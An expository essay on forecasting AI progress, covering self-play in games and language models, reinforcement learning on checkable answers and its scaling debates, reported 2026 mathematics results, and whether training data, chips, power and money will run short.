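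OpenAI Five trained without data from human games. It played Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight over a map, and beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. Training was difficult because a game involves about 20,000 decisions, compared with roughly 80 moves in chess, and a win or loss at the end gives little indication of which decisions mattered. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) describe using their own knowledge of the game to add rewards for intermediate events such as collecting resources, which they found were important for successful training. They also wrote fixed rules for buying items and supported only 17 of the game's 117 characters.

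OpenAI estimated that the system practiced for the equivalent of about 45,000 years over ten months. Training took about 7 × 10^22 operations, within a factor of ten of what GPT-3 needed a year later, but the system learned to play only one video game. It played that game well, winning 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. Excluding the 3,140 wins in which the human team quit, it still won about 99%.

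Diplomacy is the best test of whether opposed interests matter, because it has versions with and without them. In the full game, seven players compete for territory and need allies to succeed. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without human data for games in which players cannot talk. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version. In the seven-player game, one DORA agent did poorly against six agents trained on human data, and one agent trained on human data did extremely poorly against six DORAs. DORA had learned a workable way to play that was incompatible with the human way.

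The team's next agent, Diplodocus, combined self-play with a penalty for straying from a model of human play. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, its two versions had the highest average scores among everyone who played more than two games.

CICERO plays the full game of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate by private message. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues started with a language model trained on internet text and trained it further on 40,408 human games containing 12.9 million messages. They used self-play to train the planning component, again with a penalty for behaving unlike human players. Over 40 games in an online league, CICERO scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game.

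### The forecast that self-play would lead to general AI

In August 2017, after a bot had beaten professionals at a one-on-one version of Dota, OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* said that a system that learns from examples can only be as good as the examples, while in self-play the data improve as the player does. Two months later, OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play* reported that simulated robots had taught themselves to tackle and duck, and expressed "increasing confidence that self-play will be a core part of powerful AI systems".

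Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made the strongest claim for self-play. The forum post *an observation on self play* quotes an email passage headed "Self play as a key path to AGI", which it attributes to Sutskever. In his talk abstract *Meta Learning and Self Play*, he argued that self-play always provides challenges of the right difficulty, may never run out of incentives to improve, and turns compute into data.

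These claims described a route to general AI without naming a year, so they can be judged by their premises but not scored as early or late. Regularity held within the games, as AlphaGo Zero's rating rose smoothly during training. Supply also held, because more compute allowed more practice. Reach was the weak premise, because playing an opponent of equal strength keeps a game difficult but teaches only that game. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, so nothing the program learned about chess helped it at shogi. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program that was both general and strong, which is true of the algorithm but not of any trained player.

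General ability came instead from pretraining on human text. Sutskever had allowed for this in a lecture at MIT in February 2018. According to *Ilya Sutskever*, a digest of the lecture, he presented self-play as one of three routes to general intelligence and ended by predicting that larger language models would achieve surprising results.

Silver and Hassabis of DeepMind had made a more limited forecast in *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), where they suggested that similar techniques might work on other "structured problems", with protein folding as their first example. DeepMind's AlphaFold later predicted protein structures with great accuracy, but it learned mainly from structures that laboratories had already measured. Berner and colleagues limited their prediction to two-team, zero-sum environments that developers can simulate in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies, which excludes most paid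 work.

### Self-play for language models

Language models reopened the question of whether self-play could work beyond games, because they learn English, mathematics and programming in pretraining and self-play no longer has to discover them. But according to *SPADE* (2026), self-play is still harder to apply to language models than to games, because rewards are sparse and the environment is open-ended language with no fixed rules.

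The common solution is to replace the opponent with a *proposer*, a model that sets tasks for a *solver*, which may be the same model in another role. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 method by Zhao and colleagues, a model writes and solves short programming puzzles, and a Python interpreter runs the code and checks the answers. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes the usual reward, in which the solver attempts each task several times and the proposer receives 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, provided that some succeed and some fail. With eight attempts, the proposer receives 0.875 for a task solved once and 0.125 for a task solved seven times. Without the condition, the proposer could get the maximum reward by setting impossible tasks.

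This reward keeps the tasks difficult but doesn't make them useful. A proposer might learn to set tedious arithmetic that the solver often gets wrong, and the solver would improve at tedious arithmetic. Go didn't have this problem because anything an opponent did to win was relevant to winning at Go. *CompassPlay* tries to fix this by rewarding the proposer for how a task changes the solver. The check still comes from outside the models, either from running Python code or from the Lean 4 proof checker.

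Some published self-play experiments are very small. OPT-Zero, the system in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), keeps only problems that its solver sometimes gets right. It trained on four graphics processors, whereas 5,000 chips generated AlphaZero's games. Results at this scale are weak evidence of what a leading developer could achieve with the same method.

SPIRAL, also from 2025, returns to games between two opponents. A language model plays simple text games, such as a three-card version of poker, against copies of itself, and the rules decide who wins. SPIRAL reports that this practice also improved the model's scores on mathematics tests. This is evidence that self-play in games can improve skills outside them, which AlphaZero never provided. However, the model had already learned mathematics from human text and may mainly have become better at using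 it.

Some researchers have tried to do without an outside check. *SPADE* describes Self-Questioning Language Models, in which a model writes problems from a topic prompt and treats its own most common answer as correct. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 45% of the time, this method rewards the wrong answer. *SPADE* also notes that R-Zero, another method that starts without data, reached a plateau, and that its successor PasoDoble improved further by basing problems on a store of pretraining knowledge. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a third role, a judge, to the proposer and solver. A model acting as judge can mark an essay, which a Python interpreter can't, but the quality of its marks depends on its judgement.

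The most ambitious proposals would remove human text from pretraining. In *Position*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue that models trained to predict text tie their reasoning too closely to what they have memorised. Their evidence is that the models' reasoning transferred poorly in tests using obscure programming languages. They propose teaching reasoning first, by reinforcement learning from scratch on artificial tasks.

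*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) tests a related idea, in which one model writes small programs, a simulated computer runs them, and a second model learns to predict the output. The first model earns rewards for programs at the edge of what the second can predict. Neither model trains on natural data, yet the second model's loss on several natural datasets falls predictably as self-play compute grows.

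Forecasters need this kind of regularity, and this time it was measured on material outside the game. But the result is an early proof of concept, and a predictable curve can still be too shallow to matter. If each tenfold increase in compute closed a tenth of the remaining gap to a model trained on ordinary text, closing half the gap would take nearly seven such increases, or about four million times the compute.

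## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the automatic scoring that made self-play work in Go, but it starts from a pretrained language model. The model trains on tasks with checkable answers, such as calculations with a known result, code that comes with tests, and formal proofs. The Chinese company DeepSeek used RLVR to train DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers.

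### One training step

DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same problem:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, each with its own reasoning.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives it a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Each answer then gets a score, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
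4. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in answers with positive scores more likely, and the tokens in answers with negative scores less likely. A cap limits how much any one step can change.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong answer scores −0.58. If only one answer had been right, it would have scored 2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. The check covers only the final answer, so the detours in a right answer get the same credit as the useful steps. Useful steps appear in right answers more often than detours do, so training can separate the two, but only over many problems.

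Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model learns nothing from a problem if all eight of its answers are wrong, because every score is zero. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will produce at least one right answer in about 8% of groups of eight. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, only about one group in 1,250 will contain a right answer. A language model with random parameters would almost never earn a reward, so pretraining has to come first. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, could start from random moves because every game had a winner. A model also learns nothing from problems it always solves, so developers have to keep finding harder ones.

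### What more compute buys

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) measuring how the results of RLVR change with compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed on problems held back from training, R₀ is that share at the start, and C is the compute spent on RLVR. A is the ceiling on R, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B equal to 1, a model that starts at 30% and has a ceiling of 61% reaches 45.5% when C equals M, about 58% with ten times that compute, and 60.7% with a hundred times.

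In their largest run, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 50,000. This supports the regularity premise, although a twofold extrapolation is a much easier test than the nearly 200-fold one that the pretraining law passed with Chinchilla. The formula also assumes a fixed model and fixed training problems. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer answers slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling, and a larger model overtook the smaller one using a sixth of the RLVR compute. So when a run levels off, developers have reached the limit of one recipe on one model, and they may be able to change either.

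Early results often can't show whether a ceiling is close. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted two formulas to the first 200 steps of two training runs. One was an S-curve, which levels off, and the other had no ceiling, with each tenfold increase in compute adding the same gain. The two fits were often nearly identical. The team then continued the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the formula with no ceiling, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions were also less reliable for tests of coding and planning than for mathematics, so a curve fitted to mathematics results may be a poor guide to other work.

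### A million times more compute

The best-known pessimistic estimate comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published in October 2025. Ord started from two charts that OpenAI released with o1, its first reasoning model. In the first chart, 100 times more compute for answering questions raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%. In the second, 100 times more RLVR compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RLVR compute. OpenAI's later curve for o3 was roughly consistent with this, rising from 26% to 88% with 10,000 times more compute.

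Ord then compared this with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more compute than the last. Earlier studies suggest that developers would need about 1,000 times more compute per answer to get the same gain. Doubling those three orders of magnitude gives six, so a gain of that size would take about a million times more RLVR compute.

Scaling up RLVR had looked cheap because spending on it started near zero. When RLVR cost 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raised the total training cost by less than a tenth. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord judged from a chart by the developer xAI that its Grok 4 model had already reached that point in July 2025, and concluded that more RLVR compute could not feasibly deliver even one more GPT-sized step.

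Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RLVR helps largely by letting models make use of longer answers, but treats the 10,000-fold figure with caution because OpenAI had removed the compute numbers from the o1 charts, which contained few data points. Better methods can also steepen the curve. Khatri and colleagues' recipe gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as GRPO, though in much smaller runs than OpenAI's. If the slope doubled, Ord's million-fold increase in compute would become a thousand-fold increase.

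Reaching a given score also got cheaper. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million tokens, at roughly a third of the cost.

Developers have not published the RLVR compute behind their 2026 models, so outsiders cannot check the million-fold figure directly. Ord's broader suggestion, that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, looks weaker. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reported a "step change" in performance from one new model, although OpenAI did not say how much of the improvement came from compute.

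### One more scale-up

Some optimists argued that developers had been training on poor *environments* (tasks packaged with the tools to attempt them and a check on the result), and that progress from RLVR would jump once companies obtained good ones. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) argues that companies had been improving their environments all along, so the existing trend already included those gains. On this view, a steady trend is the sum of many advances that each look like a breakthrough to the people who make them, and progress would slow down without new ones.

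Redwood expected better environments to matter and saw no shortage of money for them, since a large developer could spend $1 billion on a million environments at $1,000 each. But Redwood estimated that even a fourfold gain in effective compute was equal to only about half a year of ordinary progress. It counted perhaps two advances in 20 years that had clearly broken the trend, and thought better environments were unlikely to be the next.

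AI models' progress in mathematics jumped in 2026, from contest problems to some of the most famous open problems in the field. That counts against Redwood's general expectation of steady progress, at least in mathematics. It is weaker evidence about environments, because outsiders don't know what caused the jump. Redwood was also writing mainly about software engineering, and doubted that better methods for checking proofs would help much there.

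### Does RLVR add abilities?

If RLVR only brings out what pretraining has already put into a model, a forecaster can't extrapolate it for long without also extrapolating pretraining. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original *base models* overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead after 128 attempts.

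A hypothetical example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 1% of the time. Its pass@1 is 1%, but its pass@256 is 92%. RLVR raises the success rate to 50% on 60 of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other 40. Pass@1 rises to 30%, while pass@256 falls to 60%.

A base model might reach some right answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of them, at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. They also found that the base models already assigned reasonable probability to the trained models' reasoning. *Distillation*, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did extend the range of problems that model could solve.

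One reply is that the RLVR runs were too short. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a small model for about 2,000 steps and reported solution strategies beyond those of the base model. Another reply is that the comparison can change if a right answer counts only when the reasoning is also correct. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Wen and others showing this.

In Cheng and colleagues' own experiments, RLVR on mathematics problems usually lowered pass@1024 on mathematics tests. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, RLVR raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. About 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach that was missing from 16 base-model attempts at the same question. This doesn't prove the approaches were new, since the base model might have produced them with more attempts. The team also proved,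 for a simplified model, that changing how often a system picks its existing strategies is enough to raise or lower pass@k.

Chess gives a clearer view because a program can score every move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on human games, trained them on examples of reasoning, and then applied RLVR to chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, RLVR mostly raised the probability of right moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a right move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three choices, but it also raised the probability of wrong moves.

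Cai and colleagues worked around the problem of groups with no right answer. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems near or beyond the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it briefly on a teacher model's solutions, and then ran RLVR. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by half a point. The new ideas came partly from the teacher, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation.

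Yue and colleagues' result therefore holds for many short runs on small models but is not a general law. It also matters less for long problems than it might seem. If a proof needs 100 steps and a base model gets each one right 90% of the time, the model will complete the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. If RLVR raises the rate per step to 99%, the model will succeed 37% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but only the trained model is likely to finish the proof within a few attempts.

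### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics should suit RLVR better than almost any other field, because proof checkers such as Lean can verify even very long proofs. In an interview with Epoch AI before the main 2026 results, the mathematician Daniel Litt compared the open problems that AI had solved to the easier half of a contest for school students. He thought the models were weak in number theory and algebraic geometry, and said they could not do any task that takes a person six months.

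In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes the conjecture as simple to explain and mathematically deep. Around the start of August, OpenAI released solutions to ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. In September, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had produced further results on long-standing problems, in fields from high-dimensional geometry to group theory, and that Anthropic and Google had also made advances. The writer Benjamin Todd reported in October 2026 that models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September.

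On 8 September, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It settles one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's system proved that a smoothly moving fluid can develop a *singularity*, a point where its speed grows without limit in a finite time, even when the force acting on the fluid is smooth. A version of the proof passed the Lean checker.

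In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers. Litt had found the models weak in number theory, among other fields.

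These results are strong evidence that training on checkable tasks can help models solve problems that nobody has solved. They don't show whether the gains extend to work that a program can't check. The success rate is also unclear. OpenAI tried every open Millennium Prize problem before moving its agents to Navier–Stokes, which looked the most promising. Writing about the ten problems released in August, Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI had not said how many others it had tried without success.

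### Dividing the credit

OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes proof shows that one result can have many causes. The model was new, and OpenAI switched to a further-trained version during the project. Groups of AI agents worked on different forms of the problem, and they could run code and use a stored copy of the internet. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in around 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and used another AI tool to pass the best ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and reached the proof 88 hours after the project began. The work on Navier–Stokes alone used about 130 billion output tokens.

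People had also done much of the mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the proof relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who built singularities by combining an infinite series of well-behaved solutions. Their construction needed a non-smooth force, and the AI system found a way to make it smooth. An OpenAI researcher put the computing cost at several million dollars.

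The ten problems from August needed far less computation. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total. Willison reads the figure as a limit for each problem. Either way, large teams of agents and huge token budgets cannot explain all of the year's results. Prompts also contributed. After one OpenAI proof, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of the prompt was there to make the model put in enough effort.

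Even with full records, some of the improvement could not be divided between RLVR and longer reasoning. Ord found that most of the improvement from a base model to an early reasoning model came from producing roughly 30 times as much reasoning, and that RLVR added much less when the length stayed the same. But the base model could not have made good use of the extra length without RLVR, so most of the gain required both.

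Pretraining and RLVR interact in a similar way. Shen and colleagues found that a model's loss after pretraining predicted its chess score after RLVR very well, and that models pretrained on more games improved faster during RLVR. The team saw the same pattern in a billion-parameter language model it trained on mathematics. The best share of the budget to spend on RLVR grew with the total budget, rising from 5% to 32% for the smallest model in that comparison.

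The invented scores below follow this pattern:

| | A little RLVR | 100 times as much RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller pretraining run | 20% | 28% |
| Larger pretraining run | 30% | 46% |

A developer who increases both pretraining and RLVR gains 26 points. If RLVR is counted first, it gets credit for 8 points and pretraining for 18. If pretraining is counted first, it gets credit for 10 points and RLVR for 16. RLVR's share of the credit is therefore 31% or 62% depending on the order, and neither figure is more correct.

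A forecaster who credits the whole gain to RLVR will estimate that each tenfold increase in RLVR compute adds 13 points. But if pretraining stays at the higher level, the next tenfold increase will add only about 8 points, and the forecast date will be too early. The forecast may still come true if pretraining keeps improving at the same pace, but then it depends on a driver the forecaster left out.

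A sceptic can make the opposite mistake by crediting everything to RLVR and predicting that progress will stop because RLVR compute can't grow much further. In the table, the larger pretraining run adds 18 points even when RLVR compute doesn't change. Developers could reduce the uncertainty by testing one model with and without RLVR, using the same number of tokens and a single agent. OpenAI published no such comparison alongside the Navier–Stokes proof.

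## Whether training data will run out

A forecast that extrapolates training compute also assumes that the supply of text will grow, because the data term in the scaling law limits how much a bigger model can gain from the same text. Data is the clearest test of the premise that supply will keep up, since researchers predicted when text would run short and some of those years have passed.

### The stock of text and the date

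The best-known estimate is *Will we run out of data?* (2022) by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, which they revised in 2024. They counted text that people had written and published on the open web. Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, an average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

All three inputs are uncertain, and a simulation across their ranges gave a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of this text is of poor quality. Studies of filtering suggested that, after removing duplicates, developers could use 10% to 40% of it without much harm to the model. Developers can also train on the same text several times, which the team treated as multiplying the stock by three to five. Middle values of 20% and 3.9 give an effective stock of about 400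 trillion tokens (510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.9). In their 2024 summary, Villalobos and colleagues put it at around 300 trillion, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The largest training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would grow 30-fold and reach the stock of 300 trillion tokens in ln 30 / ln 2.4, or 3.9, years, which is in 2028. The team's full model, which also used compute to project demand, gave the same median year and an 80% range of 2026 to 2032. Demand grows so fast that doubling the stock would delay the date by less than ten months. The date would come sooner if developers trained small models on extra text to save running costs. At five times the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, it would be 2027.

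The 2022 version predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It estimated the stock at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that roughly half of a good training set had to come from books, scientific papers and similar sources. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web text could do better than those sources, which raised the estimate fivefold. The discovery that repeating data does little harm raised it another two- to fivefold. Together, these changes equal 2.6 to 3.7 years of growth in demand, so most of the four-year shift in the forecast came from correcting the estimate of how much existing text was usable.

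Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to find other data or learn to use less, so they did not predict that progress would stop in 2028. However, they thought progress beyond 2030 would require new methods.

### Stretching the supply

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure the effect of repetition. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that went through 44 billion tokens four times had a loss only 0.5% higher than one that went through 178 billion different tokens once. The team's formula gives the amount of fresh text, D′, that would be as useful as the repeated text:

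D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R\* is a fitted constant of about 15. Four passes are therefore worth 3.7 times as much as one pass, and 16 passes are worth 10.5 times as much. More passes can never raise this above 16 times. The formula overstates the value of very many passes, because models trained for 44 passes got worse partway through training.

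Later methods extract more from each token. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes a recipe that combines repeated data, larger models, stronger protection against memorising and the pooled predictions of several models. The recipe needed about a fifth as much data as the baseline, although the test used only 200 million tokens. But *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that the best results can require so many sequential training steps that the run takes impractically long.

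Filtering improves a training set by discarding most of the available text, but developers can make some of the discarded text usable by rewriting it. In *From Data to Device* (2026), a team building a German language model had another model rewrite 84 billion tokens of low-quality text as textbook passages and blog posts. Training on the rewritten text alone worked about as well as training on text that was originally of higher quality.

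Images, audio and video could plausibly triple the available data, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024). Private messages and closed social networks also contain a lot of text, but Villalobos and colleagues thought that using it would gravely violate people's privacy and delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. They also considered paying people to write. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

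If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, the measured or estimated gains translate into these delays:

| Method | Gain in effective data | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Four passes over the same text | 3.7-fold | 1.5 years |
| Sixteen passes | 10.5-fold | 2.7 years |
| Mixing in computer code | 2-fold | 0.8 years |
| Images, audio and video | 3-fold | 1.3 years |
| The 2025 data-saving recipe | 5.2-fold | 1.9 years |

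Adding the delays together would overstate the total, because the methods overlap and the 2028 date already allows for some repetition. Each method also gives a one-time gain, while demand for data keeps multiplying. Text written by models could keep pace with demand for longer, because developers can produce more of it as they get more compute.

### Text that models write

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. The models deteriorated, an effect known as *model collapse*.

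When models are trained on the output of earlier models, rare material disappears first. A phrase that makes up one in a thousand phrases in a text has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of a thousand. A model trained only on a sample without the phrase can't learn it, and neither can later models trained only on that model's output. In one experiment that kept a random 10% of the original data at every generation, performance fell only slightly.

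Theorists disagree about how far mixing real and synthetic data solves the problem. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that errors keep growing if each generation's output replaces the earlier data, but soon level off if developers add it to the real data. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that mixing generally fails unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. One of its comparisons is between a mixture and the same amount of purely real data, which a developer who has run out of real data wouldn't have. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that models can avoid collapse even as the real share approaches zero, but only under certain assumptions, without which collapse can be arbitrarily fast.

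Developers mostly use synthetic text more carefully than researchers did in the collapse experiments. They have a model rephrase human-written documents, or they keep only output that passes a check. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Trinity Large, a model trained on 17 trillion tokens, mostly by rephrasing web pages. The Korean developer Upstage prepared 19.7 trillion tokens for Solar Open, of which 4.5 trillion were synthetic. The synthetic share reached 64% in later phases of training, according to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026). These models show that synthetic text works at this scale, but they don't show how much worse the models would have been without it.

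Rephrasing also takes little compute. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters, the size the German team used, could write 8 trillion tokens with about 1.3 × 10^23 operations. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese model released in 2026, took about 10^25 operations by the usual 6ND rule, counting only the parameters active for each token. Generating the rephrased text would add slightly more than 1% to that total, or perhaps twice as much if processing the original documents is included.

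The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that collapse remains a risk in fields such as creative writing and strategic planning, where a program can't filter out the mistakes.

### Training sets in 2026

Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. The Chinese developer Moonshot used 15.5 trillion for *Kimi K2* (2025). *Motif 3* (2026) reports using 12.5 trillion, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion for V4-Pro. An increase from 15 trillion to 33 trillion in about two years is roughly 1.5-fold growth a year, well below the 2.4-fold that Villalobos and colleagues projected. At the slower rate, training sets would reach 300 trillion tokens around the end of 2031. These figures cover only developers that publish them, and the leading American companies may be using more.

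The slower growth doesn't prove that developers are short of text. DeepSeek had collected more than 32 trillion tokens, so it trained V4-Pro on each one only about once on average and could have reused them. Developers have also moved compute into reinforcement learning, which needs less new text.

OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* cites earlier claims by Elon Musk that developers had used up all human data and by Ilya Sutskever that the world had reached "peak data". Musk's claim is hard to defend when even a training set twice the size of Llama 3's is only about a ninth of the estimated effective stock. Sutskever's claim holds up better if read as a prediction that developers would get less of their progress from additional web text.

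The prospect of a shortage has so far changed what developers train on, but there is no clear sign that it has slowed AI progress overall. Its effect on cost is harder to judge, because developers would have paid for better data even with unlimited web text.

### Tasks and training environments

In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training data. If it writes eight 10,000-token answers to one problem, that yields 80,000 tokens. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) argues that this could let training compute keep growing even if human-provided data grows much more slowly. Developers still need good problems, working environments and reliable checks, and the supply of these has become the newer limit on data. To teach Kimi K2 to use tools, Moonshot built a large system for generating tasks and trained the model in both real and simulated environments.

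Better data may also account for much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. Estimates of effective compute count improvements that extra computation can't explain as algorithmic progress, so they include gains from better training data. DeepSeek-V4-Flash beats an older DeepSeek base model on most tests while using about a third as many active parameters, which DeepSeek attributes to the model's design, data and training methods together. Moonshot similarly attributes a 2.5-fold gain in Kimi K3's efficiency to several causes, including "data recipes", according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*. Neither company says how much of the improvement came from data.

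Gains from data are real, but if they make up most of the trend in algorithmic progress, a forecaster who extrapolates that trend is also assuming a continuing supply of expert work. In that case, the gains may also be limited to the skills that the new data cover. Pessimists see a return to the expert systems of the 1980s, when companies paid specialists to turn their knowledge into rules, and doubt that anyone can cover every job this way. Optimists expect companies to keep finding valuable skills that models lack and building tasks to teach them. They also expect AI to do more of this work and some skills to carry over to new tasks.

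The cost depends mainly on how many environments each job needs, which nobody has measured well. If 1,000 occupations need 10,000 environments each, at the $1,000 apiece that Redwood Research assumed, the total is $10 billion. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent about that much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If each environment instead takes an expert a week or two and costs $10,000, the total is $100 billion. Both totals assume that developers can build a reliable check for every occupation, which is more doubtful than their ability to pay.

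### Chips, power and money

In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI compared data with other inputs by estimating the largest training run each would allow by 2030. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the largest run in 2030 would need about 2 × 10^29 operations, or 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used.

| Input | Largest possible run (operations) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 2 to 45 gigawatts across several US sites |
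| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 20 million to 400 million chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens, including other media |
| Time | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | Calculations that have to happen in sequence |

Epoch AI expected power to become the limit first, followed by chips. Its estimate for data has the widest range, a factor of more than 3,000, because it depends on how well the substitutes for text work.

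The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1, which needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected better chips to make training four times as power-efficient and simpler arithmetic to double that. Runs would also last three times as long, so they would need a third as much power at any one time. Together, these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or roughly 6 gigawatts. All US data centres together averaged about 20 gigawatts in 2024. Developers could pay for new gas or solar plants, but these would take three to five years.

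In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training runs have been growing faster than the total stock of chips, which is possible only while each run uses a small share of it. In a 2025 study commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI put that share at about 2.5%. If runs grow 4.5-fold a year and installed capacity grows 2.3-fold, the share nearly doubles each year and would reach 26% in about three and a half years, or early 2029. Epoch AI had estimated that a single run might use at most 26%.

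Money could run short at about the same time. Anthropic's spending on compute has been quadrupling every year and reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Two more years at that pace would bring it to about $640 billion.

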